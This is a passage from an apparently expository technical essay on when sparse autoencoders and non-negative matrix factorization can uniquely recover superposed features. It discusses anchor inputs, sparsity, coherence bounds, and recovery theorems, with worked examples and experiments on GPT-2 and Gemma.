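Anchor inputs lie deeper inside the cloud of activations when more features are active at once. The squared length of a sum of 40 unit vectors is 40 plus the overlaps between them. If the vectors are nearly orthogonal and the overlaps roughly cancel, the length is √40, or about 6.3. An input with one active feature has a length of 1 and lies near the middle of a cloud of such sums. Successive projection begins with the longest vector, so it would start with an input on which many features are active. Variation in strength can help, because an anchor input with strength 10 would be longer than the typical mixture. A feature therefore has to occur alone at a strength that few mixtures match in length.

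The usual way to rescale the data, dividing every activation vector by its length, doesn't solve the problem. It puts all the vectors on a sphere, where every distinct point is a corner of their convex hull. The anchor inputs become corners again, but so does every mixture.

Dividing by the sum of the coordinates, as in the proof for anchor words, works better when the activations are non-negative, because mixtures then stay inside the hull. But Gillis warns that this rescaling amplifies the noise in short vectors, which would affect anchor inputs most, since they are shorter than inputs with many active features. When activations have both signs, the sum no longer works, and the analyst needs a vector that has a positive inner product with every activation. Such a vector exists only if the cone is pointed, so this rescaling is impossible when the features positively span the space.

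### An unknown offset

So far, an input with no active features has had an activation of zero. Suppose instead that each activation is b + Dz, where z is the input's column of strengths and b is the same unknown vector for every input. SAEs usually allow for b. For example, the one in *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) adds a learned bias vector to the decoder's output.

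An offset b moves all the points together, so it does not change which of them are corners. But each corner the analyst finds is then b plus a feature direction, and the analyst has to subtract b to get the direction. If the pentagon moves by (0.5, 0), the corner for feature 2 appears at an angle of 50° instead of 72°, and its cosine with feature 1 rises from 0.31 to 0.65.

The cone is more sensitive to an offset because its definition involves the origin. If the pentagon moves by (2, 0), all five corners lie within 27° of the positive horizontal axis, so their cone is pointed. Its extreme rays pass through the corners for features 3 and 4, about 26° above and below the axis, but the true directions of these features are 144° from the axis. An analyst who ignored the offset would find two extreme rays, neither of which is a feature direction.

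Subtracting the average activation does not generally remove b. The average equals b plus the average contribution of the features, and because strengths are never negative, these contributions cancel only if the feature directions, weighted by their average strengths, sum to zero. Anchor inputs work better. If feature 1 occurs alone at two different strengths, the difference between the two activations is a multiple of its direction, whatever b is. An input with no active features would have activation b. If all features have the same maximum strength and unit length, the corners also lie on a sphere centered at b, and enough of them determine the center.

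### Finding buried anchor inputs with sparsity

A buried anchor input may be impossible to build from a few other points, even though it is not a corner. *Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Nadisic, Vandaele and colleagues, 2020) uses this property to find such points, which it calls interior vertices. The motivation is multispectral imaging, where a camera with a few color bands may photograph more materials than it has bands. This is the overcomplete case, with bands as dimensions and materials as features.

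For example, three materials might lie at the corners of a triangle and a fourth inside it, with a pure pixel for each. If a pixel can mix all the materials, the fourth is indistinguishable from a mixture of the other three. But if each pixel contains at most two materials, mixtures of the outer three lie on the sides of the triangle, and only the fourth material and its mixtures lie inside. The fourth can't be a mixture of two outer materials, so it must be a separate material.

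In general, let each input have at most k active features. Nadisic and colleagues prove that the dictionary is unique, up to order and scale, if no anchor input is a non-negative combination of k other data points, where copies of an anchor input count as a single point. The proof is short. The dictionary must consist of data points and reproduce all the data using at most k of its members at a time. An anchor input that k other points cannot reproduce must therefore be in the dictionary. The anchor inputs already reproduce all the other data, so the dictionary has no other members.

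This condition applies to the data, but the paper also gives one that applies mainly to the dictionary. If no feature direction is a non-negative combination of k others, and the active features and their strengths vary at random, the dictionary is unique with probability one as long as k is below the rank of the data. For a dictionary in general position, k < d is enough. Forty active features in 768 dimensions would easily meet this condition, even with 4,096 features or many more. The strengths need no upper limit, and the uniqueness argument uses only the signs of the code, so it also applies to directions with negative coordinates.

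This does not help with the pentagon, because in two dimensions the condition k < d allows only one active feature. When two features can be active, features 2 and 5 can together reproduce feature 1, as before.

Uniqueness does not make the dictionary easy to find. Nadisic and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for every fixed k of at least two, although separable factorization without the sparsity limit takes only polynomial time. Their algorithm works in three steps:

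1. It finds the corners of the data with Gillis's non-negative projection.
2. It repeatedly adds the data point that is farthest from anything that k of the selected points can produce, until the selected points explain all the data.
3. It discards every selected point that k of the others can reproduce.

The third step is needed because a mixture can be farther away than the interior vertex that produced it. In the triangle, a mixture of one corner and the fourth material may enter the list before the fourth material does.

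If no anchor input is a combination of k other data points, the algorithm provably succeeds on noiseless data, and its running time is polynomial for fixed k. But the exponent grows with k, because each test may have to consider every group of k candidates. For 4,096 candidates and k = 40, there are about 10⁹⁶ groups. A branch-and-bound method avoids checking most of them and is reported to be practical when the number of factors is small. So for a large dictionary in superposition, anchor inputs and sparsity can determine the features in principle, but the known algorithm with a guarantee is far too slow to find them.

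### Recovering the code from a known dictionary

Even if the analyst has found D, superposition leaves the code ambiguous without further assumptions. In the pentagon, an input with all five features at strength 0.2 has an activation of zero, and so does an input with no features. Both inputs satisfy the limit of one on total strength, so the limit that made the dictionary unique does not make the code unique.

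A limit on the number of active features can. If D has unit columns with coherence μ, and every code has at most k non-zero entries, no two codes give the same activation as long as

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Miller and colleagues restate and prove this theorem, which goes back to work on sparse representations in the 2000s. Suppose two different codes of this kind gave the same activation. Their difference s would have at most 2k non-zero entries and would satisfy Ds = 0. Let s_i be the entry with the largest absolute value. The inner product of Ds with direction i is zero, so the contributions of the other entries must cancel s_i. There are at most 2k − 1 other non-zero entries, and each contributes at most μ|s_i|, so they can cancel s_i only if (2k − 1)μ is at least 1, which the condition on k excludes.

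The pentagon has a coherence of 0.81, from pairs such as features 1 and 3, so the bound is 1.12 and only single-feature codes are guaranteed to be unique. The bound can be stricter than necessary because it also covers negative strengths. For example, Ivanitskiy and colleagues use three color directions 120° apart. Their coherence is 0.5, which guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1, but codes with two active colors are also unique if strengths are non-negative.

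For larger dictionaries, the Welch bound limits what this theorem can guarantee. With d = 768 and m = 4,096, it gives

μ ≥ √((4,096 − 768)/(768 × 4,095)) ≈ 0.0325.

Even a dictionary that reached this minimum would have (1 + 1/μ)/2 ≈ 15.9, so the worst-case guarantee holds only up to k = 15. Adding more features hardly changes this limit, because the Welch bound never exceeds 1/√d. The limit therefore grows only like √d/2, and doubling k requires about four times as many dimensions.

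In most dictionaries, the largest overlap is well above the minimum. Among the 8.4 million pairs in a random dictionary of this size, it is about 0.19, which guarantees uniqueness for only two or three active features. A single pair of directions with a cosine of 0.5 reduces the guarantee for the whole dictionary to k = 1, however close to orthogonal the other directions are.

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned an SAE to make its dictionary more orthogonal, penalizing the squared overlaps between decoder directions. The SAE had 65,536 features for a 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 20 active at a time. They then adapted the language model to the new SAE. When they swapped the feature for one first name with the feature for another, the model wrote the intended name 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without it. Accuracy on the underlying math problems did not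 change significantly. The experiment suggests that low overlap is useful in practice, but it does not establish that the codes are unique. For k = 20, the theorem requires every cosine to be below 1/39, or 0.026, and the Welch bound for this dictionary is 0.020. The directions would therefore have to be spread almost perfectly, but a penalty on the sum of squared overlaps can leave a few pairs close together.

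The coherence bound is sufficient for uniqueness but far from necessary. If every d columns of D are linearly independent, two different codes with at most d/2 active features each can never give the same activation, since their difference would make at most d columns dependent. For a generic dictionary in 768 dimensions, codes are therefore unique up to k = 384, while the coherence bound guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 15 at best. However, the larger guarantee assumes exact data, and nearly dependent columns can make two very different codes give almost the same activation. It also provides no efficient way to find the code.

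### Typical inputs and the worst case

A worst-case guarantee has to cover the combination of active features that is hardest to decode, but most inputs are easier. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compare the worst case with typical inputs for one simple decoder. They assume that D is known and that each feature is either off or on with strength 1. The decoder computes DᵀDz + b, where b is now a vector of thresholds that the analyst chooses, and sets negative values to zero. It succeeds if the non-zero entries in the result correspond exactly to the active features.

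In the pentagon, decoding can fail when features 1 and 3 are both active, because their combined activation points along feature 2, which lies between them. Before thresholding, the decoder outputs 0.62 for feature 2, which is off, and only 0.19 for each of the two active features. When the active features are neighbors, such as 1 and 2, it outputs 1.31 for both and negative values for the rest.

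Ivanitskiy and colleagues find that k can be of order √d if every set of at most k active features must be safe. They prove an exact threshold for real equiangular tight frames with more than d + 1 directions, which are dictionaries that reach the Welch bound. For these frames, the decoder works for all sets of up to ⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋ active features, which would again give 15 for μ = 0.0325. Their bounds are looser for dictionaries with random Gaussian entries. With 768 dimensions and 4,096 features, they place the threshold between 1 and 93 with a probability of at least 90%.

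If each feature is instead active independently with the same small probability, the decoder can handle on the order of d/log m active features on average. In the worst case, all k overlaps have the same sign and add up to about k/√d. With random features, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so their sum is typically about √(k/d) and the decoder can handle more active features. The logarithm appears because the decoder has to avoid errors on all m features at once.

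At realistic sizes, the random guarantee is not yet the better one. For a dictionary whose directions are evenly spread (a tight frame), the theorem allows an expected number of active features of up to

d × (1/(8 ln(2m/ε)) − μ/6),

where ε is the permitted probability of an error. With d = 768, m = 4,096, μ = 0.0325 and ε = 0.01, this is 2.9, well below the worst-case figure of 15. With the same number of features per dimension and the lowest possible coherence, the random guarantee overtakes the worst-case one only at about 8,000 dimensions. The constants in the proof are probably conservative, but the simple decoder has real limits too. With 40 active features in this example, the interference on each reading has a standard deviation of about 0.21. A threshold halfway between off and on is then 2.4 standard deviations away, and a normal approximation predicts that about 30 of the 4,056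 inactive features would cross it.

A stronger decoder can do better by considering all the features together. The standard method in compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, solves a convex problem to find the code with the smallest sum of absolute strengths among all codes that reproduce the activation. For a random dictionary, Levine gives the usual condition that d should exceed a constant times k log(m/k). For k = 40 and m = 4,096, k log(m/k) is about 185, so 768 dimensions are enough if the constant is below about 4. When the condition holds, the method recovers every code with up to k active features exactly, including the unfortunate combinations. But compressed sensing takes the dictionary D as given, as Levine also points out, so anchor inputs or some other source of information must supply D first.

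## How recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders rely on single-feature inputs

Several theorems state that an SAE recovers the true dictionary if each feature is active rarely enough. Their proofs depend on anchors, which are inputs with only one active feature, although the theorems do not mention them. As features become rarer, inputs with two or more active features become rare faster than inputs with one, and in the limit the proofs include only the inputs with one.

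### The limit of extreme sparsity

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study an SAE with no biases and no sparsity penalty. Its encoder and decoder share one matrix W, so its output for an activation x is W ReLU(Wᵀx). Each of the m features is active independently with probability 1 − S. Cui et al. prove that as S approaches 1, the true dictionary D minimizes the expected squared error if the SAE has at least m hidden units and no two feature directions have a positive cosine.

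The proof sorts inputs by their number of active features. Inputs with none have an activation of zero and cause no error. As S approaches 1, the probability of exactly one active feature, m(1 − S)S^(m−1), shrinks in proportion to 1 − S, while the probability of two or more shrinks like (1 − S)². Almost all the loss therefore comes from single-feature inputs. If feature i is active alone with strength t, the reading along its own direction is t, and every other reading is t times a cosine that is zero or negative. The ReLU removes those other readings, so the decoder returns exactly t times the direction of feature i, and the error is zero, the lowest any dictionary can achieve.

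The limit is more demanding than it looks, because m(1 − S), the average number of active features, has to be small, and not just 1 − S. For 1,000 independent features:

| Each feature is active on | Average number active | Inputs with exactly one active feature | Share among inputs with any active feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9% | 95% |
| 1 input in 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 58% |
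| 1 input in 100 | 10 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 1 input in 25 | 40 | about 1 in 10¹⁶ | about 1 in 10¹⁶ |

Only the first row resembles the theorem's setting. In that row, nearly every input with any active features is an anchor input, far more than the one per feature that separability requires.

Even in the limit, the theorem is more about recovering the dictionary than the feature strengths. Cui and colleagues give the example of three features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two mostly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with the true dictionary then returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the weakest feature look like the strongest. With three directions 120° apart and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. These examples use the same weights as the theorem, so the SAE can recover the strengths only where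 the active features do not interfere, although the theorem is worded as if it recovered them on arbitrary inputs.

For denser data, Cui and colleagues propose weighting the reconstruction error so that coordinates that mix many features count for less. With this weighting, a score measuring how well a language model can describe each SAE feature rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points on the small language model Pythia-160M. They give no recovery theorem for the method.

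### At most two features per dimension

The condition on the cosines severely limits superposition. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, points out that at most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy it. Suppose we choose one unit direction v and remove the component along v from every other direction. The inner product of two other directions a and b then changes from a·b to a·b − (a·v)(b·v). Since a·v and b·v are both zero or negative, their product is at least zero, so the new inner product is still at most zero. At most one other direction, −v, vanishes in this step. The rest satisfy the same condition in d − 1 dimensions, so each dimension accounts for at most two directions. The two opposite directions along each axis together reach the limit of 2d.

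The toy network of Elhage and colleagues that stored four features in two dimensions is exactly at this limit. Their pentagon exceeds it because neighboring features have a cosine of 0.31. If only feature 1 of the pentagon is active, with strength 1, the true dictionary gives readings of 1 for feature 1 and 0.31 for each neighbor, which makes the output 1.19 times as long as the input. In the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B, the theorem could cover at most 7,168 features, compared with the 131,072 in the dictionary discussed earlier.

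Cui and colleagues' synthetic test also breaks the condition, because it has 200 features in 20 dimensions, where at most 40 could satisfy it. Fewer true features still activated each SAE unit as the features became sparser. This supports the trend the theorem describes, but not the need for its condition. SAEs in practice also have encoder biases, which can act as thresholds that suppress small positive readings, so the 2d limit applies to this simplified encoder and not to SAEs in general.

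### Single-feature inputs can leave a choice

Even if the true dictionary is optimal, another dictionary might do equally well. Cui and colleagues state that the true dictionary is the only optimum if the SAE has exactly m units. In their proof, they work through the case of two orthogonal features in two dimensions and then assert the result for every dictionary with non-positive cosines.

The three color directions 120° apart give a counterexample (an original calculation). The dictionary's columns are these directions reversed and multiplied by √2. For a pure red input, (1, 0), the reversed green and blue columns, (0.71, −1.22) and (0.71, 1.22), each have a reading of 0.71. The reversed red column has a negative reading, so it contributes nothing. The output is 0.71 × (0.71, −1.22) + 0.71 × (0.71, 1.22) = (1, 0), the same as the input. By symmetry, pure green and pure blue are also reconstructed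 exactly, so a dictionary with every direction reversed reconstructs all the anchor inputs perfectly.

Inputs with two active colors distinguish the two dictionaries, because the reversed dictionary's squared error on every such input is four times that of the true one. The preference for the true dictionary therefore comes from the inputs that the limit discards.

An encoder that can use several units at once allows even more alternatives. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers data along a single direction v and a TopK SAE that may use two or more units. Two columns tilted away from v by the same angle θ, on opposite sides, reconstruct an activation of strength t exactly if each has strength t/(2 cos θ). Any angle below 90° works, so both columns can be almost perpendicular to v. A penalty on total strength would exclude these pairs, because they need a total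 of t/cos θ, while v needs only t. It would also exclude the reversed colors, which need twice the total strength of the true ones once their columns have unit length.

Allowing only one active unit removes the choice. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, use such a Top-1 encoder to study models that embed images and text in one space, where a concept can have different directions for each. They prove that in the limit of extreme sparsity, an SAE with enough units minimizes its loss, to leading order, by giving each image direction and each text direction its own column. The proof needs no condition on the cosines, because a unit vector always has a larger inner product with itself than with any other unit vector, so the encoder selects the matching unit whenever a feature is active alone. If the selected column w reproduces the direction v exactly, then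 (w·v)w = v, so w must equal v.

Cui and colleagues say that TopK can handle positive cosines for larger k too, but the pentagon is a counterexample. With k = 2 and only feature 1 active, TopK keeps readings of 1 and 0.31, and the second adds error to the reconstruction.

Lee and colleagues also describe an SAE with one unit fewer than there are directions. If all features are equally common and strong, the best solution typically merges the two directions with the largest cosine into one column halfway between them. The SAE then recovers neither direction, even though the data contain anchor inputs for both features.

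### How much a lone feature counts

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the role of single-feature inputs explicit in a formula. Their SAE has separate encoder and decoder matrices, W_E and W_D, and an activation function σ such as ReLU or TopK. Suppose only feature j is active, with strength z_j. The activation is then z_j d_j, where d_j is the feature's direction. Without biases, doubling the input of a ReLU or TopK encoder doubles its output, so the squared error is z_j² times the error at strength 1. Averaging over all single-feature inputs and ignoring the others gives the approximate loss

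Σ_j M_j ‖d_j − W_D σ(W_E d_j)‖²,

where M_j is the probability that feature j is active alone, multiplied by the average of z_j² when it is active.

If a feature has no anchor inputs, its M_j is zero, so the approximate loss does not depend on how the SAE treats that feature. If every M_j is positive, the approximate loss is zero exactly when the SAE reproduces every feature direction. Tang and colleagues give a four-feature example, similar to the reversed colors, in which the SAE does this without recovering any true feature.

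Training can also stop before the loss reaches zero. In one of their examples, the features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1). One unit responds to both features and has decoder column (½, ½), while the other unit never responds. A small change to the encoder or decoder alone does not reduce the loss, even though the loss is 1 and the data consist entirely of anchor inputs.

If 1 − S is at most 1/m, the true loss differs from the approximate one by at most m²C(1 − S)², where C is the largest squared error on any input. When 1 − S equals 1/m, one feature is active on average and the bound equals C, which is uninformative because neither loss can exceed C. The bound falls to 1% of C only when the average number of active features falls to 0.1.

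### A benchmark with almost no anchor inputs

Tang and colleagues tested SAEs with 16,000 units on synthetic data with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions and S = 0.99. The features were independent, and the cosine between any two of their directions was at most 0.1. A feature counted as recovered if the cosine between its direction and some learned encoder direction was above a threshold, typically 0.9 or 0.95.

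These data are well outside the range of the guarantee. About ten features are active on a typical input, and the bound comes to 100C. Only about 0.04% of inputs have exactly one active feature. When a given feature is active, it is the only active feature about once in 23,000 times. The approximate loss therefore leaves out nearly all the data the SAE trains on.

A TopK SAE still recovered 84.9% of the 1,000 features. About 44 of the default dataset's 100,000 inputs should have a single active feature, so at most about 44 features can be expected to have an anchor input. The SAE must therefore have recovered about 800 features without one. In another run, with at most 32 active units, a TopK SAE recovered all 1,000.

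The experiments with other levels of sparsity support the same conclusion. Their row labels seem to give the probability that a feature is active, not inactive, as the text says, because the row labeled 0.01 repeats the results for S = 0.99. In the row labeled 0.1, a TopK SAE recovered 98.8% of the features. Under either interpretation of that label, a typical input has at least 100 active features, and anchor inputs are practically nonexistent.

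So an SAE can find the dictionary without anchor inputs, at least when features are independent and superposition is mild. This benchmark has only 1.3 features per dimension, compared with 37 in the Gemma dictionary. Recovery also depends heavily on the method. A plain ReLU SAE recovered none of the features from the same data, and its average best cosine was 0.205, while 16,000 random directions would reach about 0.15.

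Tang and colleagues list the assumption of extreme sparsity as a limitation and call for an analysis of moderate sparsity. Some theorems already avoid this assumption. For instance, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) tests its recovery theorem on inputs that each have exactly s active features. Other guarantees use how the sets of active features overlap.

### Feature anchoring

Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring as a remedy for the remaining ambiguity. Despite the similar name, it does not require the analyst to find anchors in the data, as separability does, but uses some feature directions that the analyst already knows. It adds to the training loss a penalty on the squared distance between these directions and the first few encoder rows and decoder columns.

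On the benchmark, the analyst supplied 100 of the 1,000 true directions:

| Type of SAE | Recovered without anchoring | Recovered with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU (a fixed threshold for each unit) | 0% | 0% |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| BatchTopK (the limit applies to a batch of inputs) | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Matryoshka (trained at several sparsity levels at once) | 83.7% | 87.3% |

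The gains are modest given how much the analyst has to know. A TopK SAE without anchoring would miss about 15 of the 100 supplied directions, so supplying them could account for 1.5 of the 2.7 points. In a separate table, anchoring raised a ReLU SAE from 0% to 100% with 800 features, but the average best cosine was only 0.436. These figures are inconsistent, because if every feature had a match above 0.9, the average would be above 0.9 too.

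True directions are unknown in a real network, so for image embeddings from the model CLIP, Tang and colleagues used the average embedding of each ImageNet class instead. When they supplied 30 of these averages, the share of class averages that a TopK SAE matched rose from 0% to 24%. Each class average also contains the average contribution of everything else in the pictures, so it is not an anchor input. Averages with a large common component resemble one another, which could explain why 30 supplied directions produced matches for about 240 classes.

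### What an optimal dictionary must satisfy

Dorrell, by contrast, makes no assumption about how the data arose. He asks what properties a solution must have to minimize the squared error plus a penalty on total strength, with non-negative strengths, unit-length directions and a bias. He leaves out the encoder, so the strengths can take whatever non-negative values minimize this objective.

The central condition comes from a small change to two features. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for dogs and one for labradors, with an angle θ between their directions. If we add a small multiple ε of the dog direction to the labrador direction, and lower the dog strength on each input by ε times the labrador strength, the reconstruction stays the same. The average dog strength falls by ε times the average labrador strength. The labrador direction becomes longer by about ε cos θ, and scaling it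 back to unit length raises the labrador strengths by that proportion. The sum of the two average strengths therefore falls by about ε(1 − cos θ) times the average labrador strength.

The trade fails if the labrador feature is sometimes active while the dog feature is off, because the dog strength would then become negative. To prevent this, the dog strength has to rise on every input by ε times the largest labrador strength found while the dog feature is off, and the bias can cancel the effect on the reconstruction. For features i and j in place of dogs and labradors, the trade does not pay as long as

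the largest z_j while feature i is off ≥ (1 − cos θ_ij) E[z_j],

where E[z_j] is the average of z_j over all inputs, including those where it is zero. Since every labrador is a dog, the left side is zero in the example. The pair cannot be part of an optimal dictionary unless the two directions coincide. Dorrell uses this to explain feature absorption, in which a general feature stays silent on inputs that a more specific one covers.

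The full condition covers trades with all the other features at once. Each input on which feature i is off gives a vector with entries z_j/E[z_j], one for every other feature j. The vector with entries 1 − cos θ_ij must lie in the convex hull of these vectors. This hull differs from the one used in a corner search because its points are codes, not activations.

### Anchor inputs in the hull condition

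Anchor inputs make this hull easy to describe. Suppose every feature j occurs alone on some input, with strength a_j, and on some other input no feature is active. For feature i, the empty input gives a list of zeros. The anchor input for j gives a list with a_j/E[z_j] in position j and zeros elsewhere. To build the required list from these, the anchor input for j needs a weight of (1 − cos θ_ij)E[z_j]/a_j. The empty input can take up any remaining weight, so the construction works if the weights add up to at most one:

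Σ_{j≠i} (1 − cos θ_ij) E[z_j] / a_j ≤ 1.

This is Dorrell's condition for separable data, and it must hold for every feature i. If the features are nearly orthogonal, each factor 1 − cos θ_ij is close to one. If a feature is typically as strong when active as when it occurs alone, E[z_j]/a_j is the fraction of inputs on which it is active. The condition then requires at most about one active feature per input on average. With 40 active features on average, each feature would need to occur alone at about 40 times its typical strength.

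For the pentagon, the four factors 1 − cos θ_ij add up to 5, so at typical strengths each feature can be active on up to 20% of inputs. The toy network learned the pentagon when each feature was active on 10% of inputs, half that limit. Opposite directions are the hardest case because their factor is 2. Covering every arrangement of directions therefore requires the average number of active features to be at most about one half.

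The condition is sufficient for passing the hull test but not necessary. Inputs with several active features add points to the hull, which can only make the test easier to pass. Suppose the features are independent and orthogonal, so that the required list is all ones. Because the features are independent, the average of z_j over the inputs where feature i is off equals E[z_j]. The average of all the lists is therefore a list of ones, which lies in the hull even with no anchor inputs, whether 1 feature or 40 are typically active. Dorrell gives a more general version that also covers non-orthogonal directions. It is enough that, while any one feature is off, the others still take every combination of their extreme values.

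Passing the hull test does not make a dictionary optimal either. The pentagon passes, but when its features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, their activation equals that of feature 2 alone with strength 0.62. A penalty on total strength is therefore lower for feature 2 alone (0.62) than for the true code (2), so the true code is not optimal.

### Tests on GPT-2

Dorrell ran the test on an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The sample contained 65,024 tokens from OpenWebText, the SAE's training dataset. About 3,700 features were active on more than 0.5% of these tokens, giving about 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the totals to 8,800 features and 77 million pairs, again without a violation. He also tested 25 features against sets of up to 100 others, chosen because they came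 closest to failing, and found no violations.

The test for pairs is lenient. If a feature is active on 0.5% of tokens, its average strength is only 1/200 of its typical strength when active. For orthogonal directions, reaching that average on one token where the other feature is off is enough to pass. In practice, a pair therefore fails only if one feature is never active without the other. The token that lets a pair pass can also have dozens of other active features, so the result shows that none of these features is active only when another one is, but not that any of them ever occurs alone.

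Nesting does appear when the SAE processes data unlike its training data. Dorrell applied the layer-8 SAE to other layers and counted the violating pairs:

| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating pairs | 146 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Of the 22 pairs at layer 6, 18 involve the same feature. At that layer, the feature is active on every token in the first 40 positions of a text, so other features that are active only early in a text are nested inside it. At layer 8, it is active on 6% to 38% of the tokens in those positions, depending on the position.

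English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One feature that responds to foreign words in English text is active so widely on French text that ordinary grammatical features never occur without it. In Python code, a feature for stray spaces is active wherever a feature that responds to islands and beaches in English is active. On OpenWebText, these two features were never active together. Whether one feature occurs without another therefore depends on the dataset as much as on the network, and the same must be true of whether a feature occurs alone.

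### Dictionaries of unlimited width

The hull condition takes the number of features as given. If the analyst allows enough features, the problem becomes convex. Dorrell follows *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) in replacing the code Z with the matrix ZᵀZ, which holds the inner product of the codes of every pair of inputs. The objective is convex in this matrix. Only the limit on the number of features can make the problem non-convex, and that limit has no effect once there are at least N(N + 1)/2 features for N inputs. For the 65,024 tokens in the GPT-2 test, that is about 2.1 billion features. Unlike the linear program of Bittorf and colleagues, this reformulation does not provide a practical algorithm, because checking whether a matrix has the form ZᵀZ with a non-negative Z is NP-hard.

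As SAEs get wider, they approach a solution that uses at most one feature for each input, which is the best solution when width is unlimited. If an input uses two features with different directions, a single feature that points straight at the activation can replace them at a lower total strength, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. Inputs on the same ray from the bias can share a feature, and inputs very close to the bias need none. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 units on points arranged in a cross, and only four units became active, one for each arm.

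When four features along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) only ever occur alone, the data form the cross. Each ray is then a feature, and unlimited width does no harm. But if the features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) also occur together at equal strength, the optimum includes a separate direction for their combination. This mixture then acts as another anchor input, and nothing in the objective distinguishes it from a single feature.

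## Conditions that identify features without anchors

In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, a TopK SAE recovered about 800 features that had no anchor input, so something else in the data must have made them identifiable. Either of two weaker assumptions can replace anchors. The first is that the data come close enough to the pure features without reaching them, and the second is that the features occur in varied enough combinations. Only the second helps when there are more features than dimensions.

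### Sufficiently scattered data

With three topics, we can draw every word as a point in a triangle whose corners are the topics. The larger a topic's share of the word's three probabilities, the closer the point is to that topic's corner. A word with nonzero probability in only two topics lies on the side between their corners.

The anchor assumption puts a word on every corner, so the convex hull of the words is the whole triangle. Huang and colleagues replace it with the sufficiently scattered condition. The hull only has to contain the circle inscribed in the triangle, and its edges may touch the circle only where they lie along the triangle's sides. For r topics, the cone of the rows of D must contain every vector x with

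x₁ + … + x_r ≥ √(r − 1) ‖x‖.

For example, suppose six words lie on the sides, two for each pair of topics, and each word is three times as probable in one of its topics as in the other. The six points form a hexagon that contains the circle but doesn't reach any of the three corners. If that ratio is only 1.5, the hexagon cuts into the circle. The condition holds for any ratio above two. This calculation is original, as are the other uncited worked numbers in this section.

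Many triangles enclose the points and fit the data equally well, and choosing the smallest can give the wrong topics. Three sides of the hexagon lie on the true triangle, and extending the other three forms a second, upside-down triangle that also encloses the points. If the topics are equally common, the second triangle has 1.56 times the area of the true one when the ratio is three. When the ratio is 1.5, it has 0.64 times the area, so the true triangle is not the smallest.

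Huang and colleagues apply this rule to the table of word pairs, Q = DRDᵀ, by looking for the exact factorization with the smallest |det R|, where D is non-negative and its columns sum to one. The determinant corresponds to the squared area. Replacing D with DM divides |det R| by (det M)², so another factorization has a smaller determinant only if |det M| is above one. If anchors exist, M must be non-negative with columns that sum to one, and then |det M| is at most one, with equality only when M reorders the topics. Their main theorem extends this result to sufficiently scattered words.

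This optimization problem is not convex, because the average of two solutions that differ only by swapping two topics is not a solution. Huang and colleagues therefore improve one column of the unknown matrix at a time. With the other columns fixed, the determinant is linear in that column, so two small linear programs find the column's best value. The procedure usually converges within five rounds, but it is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum.

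It still worked better than anchor methods on news articles. With three topics from the TDT2 collection, clustering the articles by their estimated topics was 98% accurate, compared with 75% for the best anchor method. With 25 topics, the figures were 74% and 47%. The gains were smaller on Reuters articles, where the anchor method XRAY found more coherent topics.

### Why scattering fails under superposition

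The theorem allows R to be any symmetric matrix, so it also applies to activations. In XᵀX = Zᵀ(DᵀD)Z, the code Z takes the place of the word-topic matrix, and DᵀD that of R. The codes must then be sufficiently scattered, but the feature directions can have negative entries.

This requirement is much weaker than requiring anchor inputs. Suppose that every set of k features occurs on some input, always at equal strengths. The codes are then sufficiently scattered whenever k is less than half the number of features. For example, a layer with 81 independent features meets the condition when 40 are active on each input, even though no input comes close to containing only one feature.

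However, the theorem requires XᵀX to have rank m, which rules out superposition. The objective also fails, because det(DᵀD) is zero whenever the feature directions are linearly dependent. Every dictionary with more features than dimensions therefore attains the minimum value of zero, so the objective cannot distinguish between them.

### Isolating a feature with overlapping combinations

Sparsity can also isolate a feature. Suppose a three-dimensional layer stores four features: "French" along (1, 0, 0), "legal" along (0, 1, 0), "medical" along (0, 0, 1) and "formal" along (1, 1, 1). Each input activates two of them, so there are no anchor inputs. French legal texts all lie in the plane spanned by the first two directions, and French medical texts lie in the plane spanned by the first and third. The two planes meet in a single line, which is the direction of "French", so the analyst learns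 as much from these two groups as from a text that is French and nothing else.

One text from each group would not be enough, because a single point does not determine a plane. For a combination of k features, the analyst needs at least k inputs with different proportions to determine the subspace, and more than k to detect that the inputs lie in a common subspace. The two subspaces must also meet only in the shared direction. This holds if the 2k − 1 features in the two combinations are linearly independent, which requires d to be at least 2k − 1. Two-feature inputs from the pentagon do not meet this condition, because every pair of features spans the whole plane.

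Combinations of inputs that isolate a feature can be common even where anchor inputs are practically absent. Suppose 40 of 4,096 features, chosen at random, are active on each input. Two inputs that both contain a given feature then have about a 69% chance of sharing no others.

Nested features remain a problem. If every labrador is a dog, any two inputs with the labrador feature also share the dog feature. Their subspaces then meet in a plane that contains both directions, and the labrador direction could be any direction in that plane except the dog direction. Intersecting the subspaces of inputs about labradors and inputs about poodles, for instance, can still isolate the dog direction.

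### A theorem about two training runs

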